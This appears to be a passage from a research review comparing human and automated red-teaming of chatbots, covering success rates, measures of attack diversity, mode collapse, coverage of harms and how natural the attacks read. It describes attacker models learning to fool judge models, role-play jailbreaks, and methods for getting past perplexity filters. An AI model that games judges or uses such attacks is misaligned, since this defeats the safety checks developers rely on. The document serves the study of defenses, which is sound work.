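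There is less evidence on attacks that use a judge's feedback to improve. For one target, the paper measures how often one of the four judges would score a harmful reply above a harmless one, where guessing would give 0.5. The judge's result was 0.64 for an attack that searches for effective strings of characters and 0.48 for a version that also learns from a judge's verdicts. This is consistent with the second attack having found replies that mislead judges, but it covers only one judge and one target. Across several attacks, human ratings of harm stayed roughly level as the attacks improved by their own measure.

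Anthropic's crowdworkers had little reason to exploit a judge, since their pay did not depend on the result. Entrants in a competition with automatic verdicts and cash prizes have more reason to, so the problem can arise with human attackers too. But an attacker model can test many thousands of attempts against the judge, and will find its weak points even if nobody intended it to.

Perez and colleagues recommend that developers with an unreliable classifier use it only to pick out candidates for other classifiers or people to confirm. Human checking raises the cost of each finding, but the attacker model was not trained to satisfy the people doing the checking. Developers worried about missed harms can also lower the threshold for flagging, though they will then have more false alarms to sort through.

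### Human and machine attacks on one scale

Studies that grade the severity of crowdworkers' attacks and machine-written attacks on a single scale are hard to find, if they exist. Perez and colleagues scored both with one classifier, but only as offensive or not. Timm and colleagues used one judge to compare combinations of known techniques that experts had chosen with combinations that software had drawn at random, but they measured how often the combinations worked, not how harmful the answers were.

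Their study suggests one way around the problem. Every request concerned cyberattacks or weapons capable of mass casualties, so neither people nor attacker models could raise their success rate by collecting mild insults. If the goals are fixed in advance, experts who don't know which side obtained each reply could compare how much usable help each side got. This would not show which side pursues more serious harms when free to choose. Testing that would require giving both sides the same open-ended instructions and having the experts grade the seriousness of each goal as well as the answer.

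## How much do the attacks repeat each other?

If ten thousand successful attacks all use the same trick, they reveal one weakness, and fixing it may stop them all. A developer can learn more from a smaller set that uses many different tricks. A comparison of attackers therefore has to cover variety as well as success. Variety is harder to measure because two prompts can differ in wording, meaning, tactic or intended harm.

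### Counting repeated words

Perez and colleagues measured variety mainly by wording. Three of their measures are easiest to see on a toy set of three questions:

- What would you do if you were invisible?
- What would you steal if you were invisible?
- Which song makes you cry at family weddings?

The share of unique word triples is the number of different runs of three consecutive words divided by the total number of such runs. Each of the three questions has eight words and therefore six triples, for 18 in all. The two questions about invisibility have three triples in common ("what would you", "if you were" and "you were invisible"), so only 15 of the 18 are different, or 83%.

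Entropy also takes into account how often each triple occurs. If *p* is one triple's share of the total, then

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over all the different triples. The toy set has an entropy of 2.66. It would be 2.89 if all 18 triples were different, and 0 if they were all the same. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives a number that is easier to interpret. For the toy set this is about 14, meaning that the set is as varied as one with 14 equally common triples.

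Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score that researchers devised to compare a machine translation with a human one. It compares each prompt with other prompts from the same set. For the first question, 7 of its 8 words also occur in the second, as do 5 of its 7 word pairs, 3 of its 6 triples and 1 of its 5 runs of four words. The standard version of BLEU combines these as a geometric mean:

(7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = 0.5,

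or 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The second question also scores 50. The third scores 0 because it has no word pair in common with the others, so the average is 33. Lower scores mean more variety. Perez and colleagues compared each question with 1,000 others and used the highest score, so a single close match is enough to make a question count as repetitive.

These measures depend on the number of questions in a set. Adding a second copy of the three toy questions would halve the share of unique triples, even though the attacker would have had just as many ideas. Perez and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same number of questions, 2,598, from each source.

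### Crowdworkers fall in the middle

On these measures, the crowdworkers' questions are neither the most varied nor the most repetitive:

| Source of the questions | Self-BLEU | Unique word triples | Entropy | Offensive replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 48.5 | 69.1% | 9.25 | 11.7% |
| 280-billion attacker, zero-shot | 42.3 | 70.5% | 9.20 | 3.7% |
| 280-billion attacker, few-shot (*T* = 0.1) | 44.3 | 66.8% | 9.08 | 7.7% |
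| 280-billion attacker, supervised learning | 49.8 | 61.6% | 8.94 | 8.7% |
| 280-billion attacker, reinforcement learning (*α* = 0.4) | 51.8 | 60.5% | 8.92 | 13.9% |
| 280-billion attacker, reinforcement learning (*α* = 0.35) | 79.3 | 33.3% | 7.63 | 27.7% |
| 280-billion attacker, reinforcement learning (*α* = 0.3) | 84.4 | 23.3% | 6.81 | 42.3% |
| 7-billion attacker, zero-shot | 32.5 | 79.3% | 9.42 | 4.3% |
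| 7-billion attacker, few-shot (*T* = 0.001) | 33.7 | 79.1% | 9.40 | 13.4% |

Whether the crowdworkers' attacks or the larger attacker's zero-shot questions are more varied depends on the measure. The zero-shot questions are more varied by Self-BLEU, the crowdworkers' attacks are slightly more varied by entropy, and the shares of unique triples are almost equal. By all three measures, the strongest reinforcement learning produced far more repetition. If the entropies use natural logarithms, as their size suggests, the reinforcement learning questions are as varied as a set with about 900 equally common triples, compared with about 10,400 for the crowdworkers' attacks.

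With the larger attacker, every method that drew more offensive replies also produced less varied questions. This is to be expected, because each method makes the attacker favor questions that resemble past successes. Perez and colleagues suggest using the methods that produce varied questions to cover many possible failures, and the more successful methods to imitate a determined opponent. Supervised learning looks like a poor choice for either purpose, because the crowdworkers' questions were more successful and more varied.

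The smaller attacker is an exception to this trade-off. With few-shot prompting, its questions were more varied than the crowdworkers' on all three measures, at a similar success rate, but they also became much ruder. A rude question can be worded in many ways, so the attacker could have come to rely on rudeness without this showing up in any of the measures.

### When one question takes over

An attacker model can converge on a few successful patterns, which researchers call mode collapse. One attacker model, for example, used the word "invisible" in 78% of its questions.

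Rewarding success alone naturally leads to repetition. Suppose one type of question succeeds half the time and another succeeds 40% of the time. An attacker that uses both equally gets an average reward of 0.45 per question, while one that uses only the first type gets 0.5. The second type may reveal a different fault, but the reward gives the attacker no reason to keep asking it. The weakest penalty for drift Perez and colleagues tried did not prevent this.

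Mode collapse changes how the attacker's 42.3% success rate compares with the crowdworkers' 11.7%. Of 1,000 questions from the collapsed attacker, about 423 succeed, but if 78% of those also contain "invisible", only about 93 fall outside that pattern. Of 1,000 questions from crowdworkers, about 117 succeed.

That calculation assumes that questions about invisibility succeed as often as the attacker's other questions. They probably succeed more often, since training converged on them. If half of them succeeded, they would account for 390 of the 423 successes, leaving 33. But software can easily write more questions. At a rate of 93 per thousand, about 1,260 questions would yield as many successes outside the pattern as 1,000 questions written by crowdworkers.

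### People reuse what is quick

Some of the crowdworkers' successful attacks also repeat each other. The clearest evidence is the fill-in templates that Ganguli and colleagues found among their workers' attacks. In one template, the worker asked for an insulting term for a certain kind of person, beginning with a certain letter. With 20 kinds of people and 26 letters, a worker could produce 520 attacks from that one idea.

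Reusing a template let crowdworkers finish their paid tasks faster, whether or not the attacks succeeded. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning repeats questions because they succeed, so its repetition at least reveals a weakness in the target (or in the judge), which a crowdworker's template may not.

Human repetition is also spread over many people, so if 50 workers each relied on one template, the collection could still contain 50 different ideas. But about 50 workers wrote most of the attacks in the collection by Ganguli and colleagues, so the habits of a few people could still dominate it. Ganguli and colleagues had the impression that their attacks were more varied than those Xu and colleagues collected, which they attribute partly to the larger size of their collection, but they did not measure the difference.

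### The same idea in different words

Counting words easily detects a fill-in template or frequent use of "invisible", but it misses ideas repeated in different words. For example, "How might people behave when nobody can see them?" shares no words with the first toy question but is based on the same idea.

Embeddings are meant to solve this problem. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers often compare two lists, *u* and *v*, by their cosine distance,

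1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The average distance over all pairs of prompts measures how varied the set is. Perez and colleagues used a simple kind of embedding, an average of word vectors, to sort their successful zero-shot questions into 100 clusters. One cluster contained questions about becoming invisible, stealing something and escaping, and having a day without rules. The wording differs, but they all invite the chatbot to imagine acting without consequences.

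Measures based on word overlap and on embedding distance can give very different results. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), an attacker model trained for 24 rounds against a defender that was also being trained. By the end, between 83% and 88% of the attacks began with the same four words. The average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal had fallen by almost half, but a measure based on word triples stayed within about 4% of its starting value. A shared four-word opening adds only two common triples to attacks that average 311 characters, so it hardly affects that measure.

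Embedding distances can also be misleading, because they partly depend on the length of the attacks. In an earlier experiment, Tava (*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, 2026) found that long attacks tend to be closer together than short ones even before training. The attacks grew longer during training, so part of the apparent loss of variety came from their length. Comparing attacks of similar length reduced the measured loss from 37–39% to 28–32%.

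Embeddings can also give a high diversity score to attacks that all seek the same harm. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, found this with attackers that kept returning to one subject, such as finding out where someone lives. They therefore used a categorical distance, which is 0 for two prompts in the same category of harm and 1 for two in different categories. The average distance is the share of pairs in different categories. If 90 of 100 prompts concern privacy and 10 concern hatred, that share is only 18%, however varied the wording. This measure depends on the list of categories and ignores differences in tactics within a category.

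### How the narrowing happens

Models newer than those of 2022 also show mode collapse. In three training runs of Tava's earlier experiment, a 14-billion-parameter attacker earned a reward only for success. The average embedding distance between its attacks on the same goal fell by 37–39%, while the share of goals it achieved at the first attempt rose from at most 4% to 58–85%. Requests presented as fiction or hypothetical cases made up 14% of its successes in the first three rounds and 63% in the last three. Tava decided when to stop after seeing most of the results, which could make the loss of diversity look somewhat larger than it was.

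In two of the runs, the attacks became more varied at first, then less varied as they succeeded more often. A developer who checked for collapse only early in training would have missed it.

In the follow-up, Tava looked for the cause by comparing an attacker trained against a fixed defender with one whose defender also learned. Halfway through training, the attacker with the fixed defender had kept 50% of its original variety, and the other had kept 89%. By the end, they had kept 52% and 55%, respectively. In this single pair of runs, training the defender delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

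In the first round, successful attacks were already more alike than the attacker's overall output. Attacks that resembled a success from the previous round succeeded 10 to 14 percentage points more often than the rest. Each round of training makes such attacks more likely, so the attacker's next attempts come from a narrower range. Tava considers this the most likely explanation for the repetition, but did not test it by changing the reward.

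A smaller learning rate, which limits how much each round changes the attacker, left 71% of the original variety at the end, but the attacker also learned more slowly. Halfway through, 16% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 50% at the normal rate. When Tava compared the two attackers at similar levels of success, the slower one's attacks were no more varied.

### Paying for novelty

One remedy is curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong and colleagues proposed in 2024. It gives the attacker model extra reward for prompts that differ from its earlier ones. Suppose a familiar question scores 0.9 for harm and 0 for novelty, while a new question scores 0.6 for harm and 0.5 for novelty. If both scores count equally, the new question gets a total of 1.1 and the familiar one 0.9. Too large a bonus for novelty would reward new questions that are harmless.

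Yun and colleagues tested a version of this method that measures novelty by embedding distance. They trained target models on each method's attacks, then tested those models against attacks from all the methods, since a varied set of attacks should give broader protection. Models trained on the novelty method's attacks resisted 82.9% of the test attacks, compared with 81.5% for models trained on attacks from a simpler method without a novelty bonus. That difference is well within the variation between repeated runs. The novelty method's attacks were fairly far apart by embedding distance but fell into few categories of harm, so the attacker seems to have earned its bonus without finding many new kinds of failure.

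*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a reward that penalises similarity to a fixed set of earlier attacks. The penalty slightly reduced success on goals like those used in training, but it increased success on other goals and made the successful attacks more varied. However, when the researchers added it to the settings that had worked best without it, training failed and the attacker rarely succeeded, for reasons they could not explain.

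Beutel and colleagues give the attacker a varied list of goals, so it cannot satisfy them all with one request, but it could still use the same tactic for each. To discourage that, they use multi-step reinforcement learning, in which the attacker makes a series of attempts and gets a higher reward for those that differ from its earlier ones.

### One place for each kind of attack

Another approach is to decide in advance which kinds of attack to look for and keep the best example of each. Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) does this by rewriting prompts and storing the results in an archive. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar archive to train attacker models. Its archive is a grid of 14 categories of harm and 11 styles of attack, such as role play or slang, which gives 154 cells. A new attack can displace only attacks in its own cell,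 so many versions of one attack cannot push out a weaker attack of a different kind.

Wang and colleagues train four attackers and assign each a share of the styles. Before each attempt, the software names a category and a style, and the reward is

(probability of the right category) × (probability of the right style) × (harm score).

Suppose the instruction is to use role play. If the attacker repeats its usual attack in another style, that attack might score 0.9 for category, 0.05 for style and 0.9 for harm, which multiply to a reward of 0.04. A weaker attack that does use role play might score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, for a reward of 0.41.

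Wang and colleagues report that their method improved coverage, the share of cells containing an attack, by 27.6% over earlier methods. The sum of the harm scores in the archive, which also reflects how well the attacks worked, improved by 26.0%. These gains come partly from the test's design, because the attackers were trained to fill the same kind of grid that was used to measure them, while the earlier methods had no such instruction. A grid also can't measure coverage of any category or style that its designers left out.

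### Making old attacks stop working

Yun and colleagues change the target instead of the attacker's reward. They first train the attacker against the target and save the attacks that work. They then train the target to refuse those attacks, return the attacker to its original state and start again. The old attacks no longer earn much reward, so the attacker has to find others. The final collection contains the saved attacks from every round.

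This method builds on GFlowNet, which trains the attacker to sample many rewarding prompts instead of only the most rewarding one. Even this attacker tended to produce prompts on only a few subjects when the target was left unchanged. Changing the target increased variety for about five rounds, after which it levelled off. Retraining the target added 78 minutes to a run of about 22.5 hours.

Yun and colleagues trained one copy of the target on each version's attacks, then tested each copy with the other version's attacks. The new version succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on the old version's attacks, while the old version succeeded 0.07% of the time in the reverse test. The new version's attacks therefore seem to include most of what the old one had found, and a good deal more. The 31% is more informative than the gain of more than 400 times that Yun and colleagues report,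 because a ratio with such a small denominator could change greatly with one or two more successes.

This test has the advantage of not relying on wording, embeddings or a list of categories. The improvement looks much smaller when measured by embedding distance. With a different judge, the average distance was 0.47 for the old version and 0.53 for the new one, a gap about as large as the variation between runs.

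Tava also retrained the target repeatedly, yet the attacks became repetitive. One possible reason is that each update was small, about 12 training steps, and the attacker kept succeeding. Another is that Tava's attacker kept its training from round to round, while Yun and colleagues reset theirs each round. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by retraining the target equally thoroughly against two attackers and resetting only one of them.

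## Which kinds of harm does each find and miss?

Coverage is the share of a list of harms that a set of attacks reaches, so it depends on the list as well as the attacks. Varied wording does not ensure wide coverage. A thousand differently worded insults from the assistant would score well on any measure of varied wording, but a developer would learn only that the assistant insults people, not whether it also gives out private phone numbers or helps with fraud.

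Hu and colleagues calculate a coverage score from the 14 safety policies that accompany Llama Guard, which include violent crime, privacy and elections. They count a policy as covered if more than 10% of the attacks generated for it succeed, leaving out near-duplicates. An attack succeeds only if the target gives an unsafe reply five times out of five. They also estimate how many different topics appear in a sample of up to 1,000 successful attacks per policy. The target here was a Llama 3.1 model:

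| Attacker model | Policies covered (of 14) | Average success rate | Average number of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 |
| Untrained, told to avoid an earlier topic | 8 | 16.3% | 225 |
| Trained on successful attacks | 13 | 56.2% | 182 |
| Trained on successful attacks, with the most similar ones removed | 12 | 52.5% | 346 |

Training the attacker model on successful attacks raised its coverage from 9 policies to 13, although the attacks on each policy dealt with fewer topics. Removing similar examples from the training data nearly doubled the number of topics but reduced coverage by one policy.

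The score also depends on the target. The same prompts from the untrained attacker covered 9 policies against Llama 3.1, 10 against Qwen 3 and 11 against Mistral. A low score may reflect strong defences. If 9% of 10,000 attacks on a policy succeeded, the policy would still count as uncovered despite 900 successful attacks.

### Changing the detector and the prompt

After checking half a million replies to zero-shot questions for offensive language, Perez and colleagues searched the same replies for passages copied from the chatbot's training data. They found such passages in 1,709 replies. In 821 of these, the copied words occurred only once in the training data, so a passage does not have to be common for a chatbot to repeat it.

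Some of the copying was easy to provoke, as in the 106 cases where the question asked for a quotation. In another case, the chatbot listed its favourite books, and the list came from someone's blog post. That reply contained nothing that a classifier for offensive language is meant to flag. The researchers found copying, the second kind of harm, by using a different detector with the same questions.

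To elicit contact details, the researchers also changed the prompt, asking the attacker model for questions that ask for someone's phone number. Of 100,000 such questions, 3,206 drew a reply containing a phone number. These replies contained 2,790 different numbers, 479 of which appeared in the training data. About 200 of those belonged to helplines, such as suicide and poison-control services.

The chatbot sometimes gave helpline numbers correctly, but it also gave them in the wrong context, which could send unnecessary calls to services people need in an emergency. It almost always misused numbers that appeared fewer than 100 times in the training data, for example by presenting a hospital's number as its own. Another 72 numbers appeared only once, and some were real mobile numbers. When Perez and colleagues changed the prompt to ask about email addresses, 11,683 replies contained one.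 Of the 5,696 different addresses, 749 were in the training data.

The detector limits what such a search can find. To detect home addresses, the software looked for a number followed by the name of a city from a list of about 20,000, so it would have missed an address without a city. It found only one reply with a home address, apparently an invented one, and the researchers concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of giving out valid home addresses.

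Some harms show up only across many replies. Suppose a chatbot is rude in 2% of its replies about bakers and 20% of its replies about accountants. Each rude reply could pass for an ordinary lapse, and someone would find the bias only by asking the same questions about both groups many times.

Perez and colleagues had the attacker model write the names of 10,000 groups, using 31 groups as examples, and 100,000 questions with a gap for the name, using 20 offensive questions from the crowdworkers' conversations as examples. The chatbot spoke favourably of Jains and Sufi Muslims but often offensively about white men and other majority groups. The researchers suspect that the chatbot's written introduction caused this difference by leading it to favour minority groups whose values matched the text. A developer who tested only for prejudice against minorities would probably have missed the offensive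 replies about majority groups.

The generated list of groups also included gnomes and people who like brunch, so Perez and colleagues recommend that a human review the results. Still, the method suits software better than crowdworkers. Comparing 100 groups on 100 questions takes 10,000 conversations that differ only in the group named or the question asked, and crowdworkers paid to be creative would find that tedious.

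### Phrases missing from the human data

Perez and colleagues also compared their results with the dialogues Xu and colleagues collected from crowdworkers. Of the 100 noun phrases in the chatbot's replies that were most strongly linked to offensiveness, 37 never appeared in those dialogues. Of the 100 such phrases in the attacker model's questions, 35 never appeared in anything the crowdworkers wrote. Perez and colleagues concluded that the attacker model had uncovered failures that people had not.

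These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a new phrase isn't necessarily a new harm. The examples that Perez and colleagues give include "an idiot", "stupid questions" and "this joke". A chatbot that says "a moron" instead of "an idiot" is using a different phrase for the same insult.

The two sets of replies also came from different chatbots, and the machine-generated set was much larger. Half a million replies will contain many phrases that 78,874 messages do not, even if both sets cover the same subjects. A fairer test would also count the phrases linked to offensive replies in the human collection that are missing from the machine-generated one, but Perez and colleagues do not report that count.

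### What crowdworkers looked for

The best description of what crowdworkers tried comes from the 1,000 attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had other workers review. Reviewers could give each attack up to two of 20 topic tags. The five most common were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour, and bullying and harassment. Less common tags included child abuse, self-harm, human trafficking, terrorism and animal abuse.

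Three of the five most common tags concern insults or prejudice, perhaps partly because workers were instructed to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Workers were also encouraged to avoid topics they would find too upsetting. This was a sensible protection, but it probably reduced the number of attacks about subjects such as child abuse, so a tag being rare doesn't show that the assistant handled the subject well.

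Among the five common tags, attacks seeking non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying or cheating, succeeded relatively often. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that these attacks may be subtler. For instance, a request for help with a false excuse for missing work can be polite throughout, with no offensive words for the assistant to react to. Across the whole collection, requests for advice on violence also seemed to succeed more often than attempts to elicit offensive language.

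Reviewers often chose the tag "Other", even though the researchers had built their list of tags from published taxonomies, content moderators' rules, and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations. The crowdworkers had evidently tried attacks that the list did not cover.

To look beyond the tagged sample, Ganguli and colleagues plotted the whole collection, placing conversations with similar meanings close together. They found small clusters of attacks about animal abuse and subtle misinformation, and a cluster of 916 attempts to obtain personal information, about 2.4% of the collection. Both crowdworkers and the attacker model thus tested for privacy failures, but only Perez and colleagues could check a phone number against the chatbot's training data, since crowdworkers saw just the number, which might be real or invented.

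Ganguli and colleagues also report seeing no code-related attacks from their workers, such as requests for malicious software, although the models were trained partly on Python code. They could have mentioned code in the instructions but kept them open-ended to encourage creativity. They think a group with more specialists might have tried such attacks.

The collection also lacks role-play attacks in which the user asks the assistant to act as a malevolent character. Anthropic staff testing the models informally found that these attacks worked on one trained with human feedback. The attacks exploit the willingness to help that the model's training encouraged.

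Ganguli and colleagues also did not find or consider copyright problems, which specialists identified as a category of harm when they tested OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. Some of the passages that DeepMind's chatbot copied from its training data could raise such problems.

### Where the blind spots come from

People tend to write about what is on their minds. Several of the crowdworkers' opening questions that Perez and colleagues print as random examples concern Donald Trump, immigration or the Black Lives Matter movement, all prominent subjects in the United States at the time. The attacker model's zero-shot questions were mostly small talk.

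A person's background probably affects which harms they think of. Of the 115 US-based crowdworkers who answered the survey by Ganguli and colleagues, three described themselves as Asian and one as Hispanic, Latino or Spanish. A more varied group might well have looked for other harms.

If an attacker model's training data rarely mentions a group or subject, the model will rarely generate questions about it. Perez and colleagues tried to compensate by generating hundreds of thousands of questions, and they advise developers to examine small clusters of failures as well as large ones.

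Even a large set of questions can miss harm on a rare topic. Suppose a topic comes up once in every 100,000 questions. Half a million questions will include it about five times. If the chatbot replies offensively to 3.7% of questions on that topic, the chance of seeing at least one offensive reply among those five is about 17%. Naming the topic in the attacker's prompt solves this, but someone has to think of the topic first.

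An attacker model can succeed on a kind of harm for which it has seen no successful examples. Hu and colleagues trained theirs on attacks from the 9 policies it already covered, then tested it on the other 5. Its success rate also rose on these new policies, and it then covered 4 of them. With more than 3,000 training examples per policy, performance on the new policies declined, apparently because the attacker had become too specialised. However, even on the new policies, the attacker was given a written description of the harm to elicit.

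Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains that existing benchmarks measure only harms that people have already identified. When a model gains an unfamiliar ability, the company's red team explores how it could cause harm, helps define a new category of harm and then builds tests for it. For example, the team considered how someone might misuse an unusually persuasive model. These testers are specialists, so their work doesn't show that crowdworkers would have spotted the same danger.

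The wording of the instructions matters even after someone has chosen a harm. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* tests this with instructions from five earlier red-teaming exercises for people, including Anthropic's. The researchers rewrote the instructions to name different harms, at three levels of detail, and gave the 45 versions to an attacker model, which produced 22,500 attacks on five targets. In their statistical model, a typical difference between the kinds of harm named in the instructions changed the odds that an attack succeeded by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical difference between targets.

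More detailed instructions did not always raise the success rate. For psychological harm, the rate was 20.7% with the broadest instructions, 16.0% at the middle level and 22.7% with the most specific. For physical harm, it fell steadily from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more specific. The drop was much larger for one well-defended target, GLM-5.2, from 13.9% with broad instructions about physical harm to 5.3% with instructions that named a particular poison.

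A developer who tested only the specific instructions might conclude that GLM-5.2 was better protected against causing physical harm than it was. But the broad instructions may have succeeded more often because they led to milder requests. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities because it combined harms of different severity in one success rate. It also involved no human attackers, so the size of the effect on crowdworkers is unknown.

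### Scoring both sources on one list

Comparing coverage fairly requires a shared list of harms, which red teaming datasets lack. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) compares how several of them define harm. Anthropic's data relies on people's judgement of which reply is more harmful, while HarmBench, a widely used set of tests, starts from fixed categories such as violence and self-harm. One dataset could appear to cover more than another only because it defines harm more broadly.

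*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one list of risks, the AIR taxonomy, for both machine-written and human-curated prompts. The list has 314 narrow categories in 43 broader groups. The human-curated prompts come from AIR-Bench, a fixed set that people curated to cover these categories, so they do not represent what crowdworkers would choose to write. The machine-written prompts come from a system of language models that receives only the name of each category. The system works out scenarios in which the harm could occur and writes test prompts for them, then revises or replaces prompts that fail or drift from the category.

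Zhou and colleagues report that the machine-written prompts succeeded more often than the AIR-Bench prompts across the 43 groups. Against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, their overall success rate was 90%, compared with 21% for AIR-Bench. Much of this gap could come from the system's ability to revise prompts that failed, since the AIR-Bench prompts never changed.

The comparison shows less about coverage. Both sets of prompts span the taxonomy because their makers worked from the same list of categories. Zhou and colleagues also say that their system matches the diversity of human-curated prompts. Their evidence is a plot of embeddings for successful prompts from only three of the 43 groups, chosen at random. The machine-written prompts spread about as widely as the human ones in the plot, but it gives no diversity score.

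The experiment shows that language models can write successful attacks for many kinds of harm when given a long list of them, but not which harms they would look for without a list, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. To compare the two sources properly, researchers could give crowdworkers the same 314 category names, then repeat the exercise without giving either side a list and sort both sets of results into the taxonomy afterwards.

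Ganguli and colleagues planned a comparison of manual and automated methods in 2022 that would have come close to the second half of that test, but it is unclear whether they published it. Hu and colleagues did not compute coverage scores for any human-written set, so their scores do not provide that comparison.

Both methods can also miss harms specific to other languages and cultures, because the early work on each was centered on the US. Anthropic's crowdworkers were based there. Perez and colleagues based their 31 example groups partly on the categories that US law protects, and their phone-number detector matched the North American format. A group that faces prejudice mainly in another country could easily go untested by both methods.

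Hu and colleagues designed their measure to count each policy separately in each language. For the Llama models, 14 policies and eight languages make 112 combinations. The published policy results are for English prompts only, which leaves 98 combinations untested, so the best score of 13 policies out of 14 covers 13 of the 112.

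## Do machine-written attacks resemble what people write?

An attack can be "natural" in three different senses. It can be fluent. It can be plausible as an ordinary user's message, such as a question about the assistant's most embarrassing moment. It can also be plausible as a malicious user's message, such as a request for help with fraud presented as a scene in a novel. Fluency and plausibility don't always go together. Plenty of people would send an angry message full of typing errors, but hardly anyone would type a flawless paragraph that combines a legal disclaimer, a bedtime story and a request for stolen card numbers.

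The kind of resemblance that matters depends on what a developer wants to know. Fluent attacks are easier to learn from because a person can read them and work out what went wrong. A filter also can't block them just for looking strange. To estimate how often harmless users will receive offensive replies, a developer needs messages like theirs. Estimating the damage from misuse requires messages like those of people who misuse assistants.

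A developer looking for weaknesses of any kind can be less strict about whether machine-written attacks resemble what people write. Perez and colleagues warned in 2022 that outsiders could also use language models to attack commercial assistants automatically and on a large scale, so a malicious user may send a message that no person would have written.

### Keeping the questions readable

The 2022 method kept its questions fluent by using an attacker model that had learned from human text, sampling only from the most likely words that together made up 95% of the probability, and penalizing drift. Without the limit on sampling, up to one word in 20 would come from the remaining, less likely words, so a 12-word question could have a 46% chance of containing at least one. Even with the weakest penalty for drift, the typical question was good English.

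Later studies often measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. If the model gives the *N* words or word fragments in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A text has a perplexity of 10 if the model gives every word a probability of one in ten. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports perplexity for successful attacks by four automated methods, here against the small chatbot Vicuna:

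| Method | How it writes attacks | Perplexity | Goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | A language model applies tactics taken from real conversations | 8.65 | 93.1% |
| PAIR | A language model revises its attempts | 9.42 | 94.3% |
| AutoDAN | Software varies attacks that people wrote | 13.74 | 89.3% |
| GCG | Software searches for effective strings | 4,063 | 89.9% |

The strings from GCG worked almost as often as the readable attacks, but a filter could easily detect them. Diao, Mou and colleagues note in *AutoRed* (2025) that AutoDAN's smoother text gets past detectors that flag high perplexity.

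The small differences at the top of the table don't show which method produces the most human-sounding text. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to another language model, and human writing is often less predictable than machine writing. The comparison also includes no messages typed by people. Real users' slang and spelling mistakes could well have higher perplexity than PAIR's tidy sentences.

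### Rambling prompts with high scores

Training attackers for success and variety can produce attacks that are no longer fluent. Wang and colleagues, who reward their attackers for covering a grid of harms and styles, print examples of their starting material and final attacks. The starting examples mostly read like something a person could have written. One asks in slang for a tool that would let students avoid studying, and another sets out the plot of a bank robbery.

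The final attacks usually begin with a recognisable instruction and then become incoherent. One describes a girl as both 13 and 19 years old and uses "rumour" or a variant of it nine times. More than half of the eleven examples end mid-sentence.

All eleven still received high harm scores, from 0.798 to 0.998 out of 1. The attack about rumours scored 0.905, although the printed part of the reply only calls it an interesting start to a story and suggests ways to make it clearer. The paper prints only the openings of the replies, so the rest may contain something worse. But the judge reads the attack together with the reply, so alarming words in the attack could also have raised the score.

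Part of the explanation may be the reward, which multiplies scores for category, style and harm. An attacker can write nonsense without lowering its reward as long as those three scores stay high. Another likely reason is that Wang and colleagues built their attackers on GPT-2, a model from 2019. The starting examples came from a benchmark that the researchers had expanded with PAIR, not from GPT-2. GPT-2 may already have rambled when it first learned to imitate them, so reinforcement learning may not have caused the nonsense.

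Measures of variety can't detect this problem, and prompts that have it may even score higher. In *Be a Multitude to Itself*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) create variants of attacks in several ways. One is to shuffle a prompt's words and have a model build a new prompt from them. Another is to shorten the prompt by cutting it off, clipping keywords or having a model compress it. The shortened prompts scored as the most varied in wording and meaning, but they succeeded 56% of the time on average, compared with 67% for the prompts before any of these changes. The study mainly measures success and variety, which don't show whether a person would write such a prompt.

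### Keeping to the request

An attacker model can write a fluent attack that fails to test the intended harm. For example, if it turns a request for burglary instructions into a request for a crime story, the target may comply without giving any dangerous help.

WildTeaming uses two filters to prevent this. One discards rewritten attacks that have strayed from the original request, and the other discards those that have become too mild. In a test against Vicuna, WildTeaming achieved 95.1% of the goals with or without the filters, but the filters reduced the average number of attempts needed for a success from 3.64 to 2.46.

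Hu and colleagues treat fidelity, coverage and variety as objectives, and find that improving one can make another worse. They also describe their attacks as human-readable, which is a claim about fluency and doesn't show that people would write such messages.

### Are crowdworkers natural?

Crowdworkers write as people do, but in unusual circumstances, because researchers pay them to provoke a chatbot. Ganguli and colleagues also asked theirs to avoid obvious profanity, which someone abusing a chatbot for their own purposes has no reason to avoid.

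Crowdworkers are probably a poor guide to ordinary users. In the 2022 comparison, 35.6% of their opening questions were offensive, compared with 2.3% of the attacker model's zero-shot questions. For a rough comparison, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) counted the user as toxic in about 5% of the 2.2 million chatbot conversations in six public collections.

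That 5% figure is much closer to the attacker model's than to the crowdworkers', though the studies used different classifiers. The rate for an ordinary user's single message may be even lower, because a whole conversation gives a user more chances to be offensive than a single question does, and because the collections include conversations from hacking events, where some people were trying to provoke the chatbot.

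The zero-shot questions aren't typical of ordinary use either. They were mostly small talk, whereas many people ask an assistant to fix a spreadsheet or draft a letter. Ordinary users might therefore get offensive replies more or less often than the 3.7% rate for zero-shot questions.

### Attacks from real conversations

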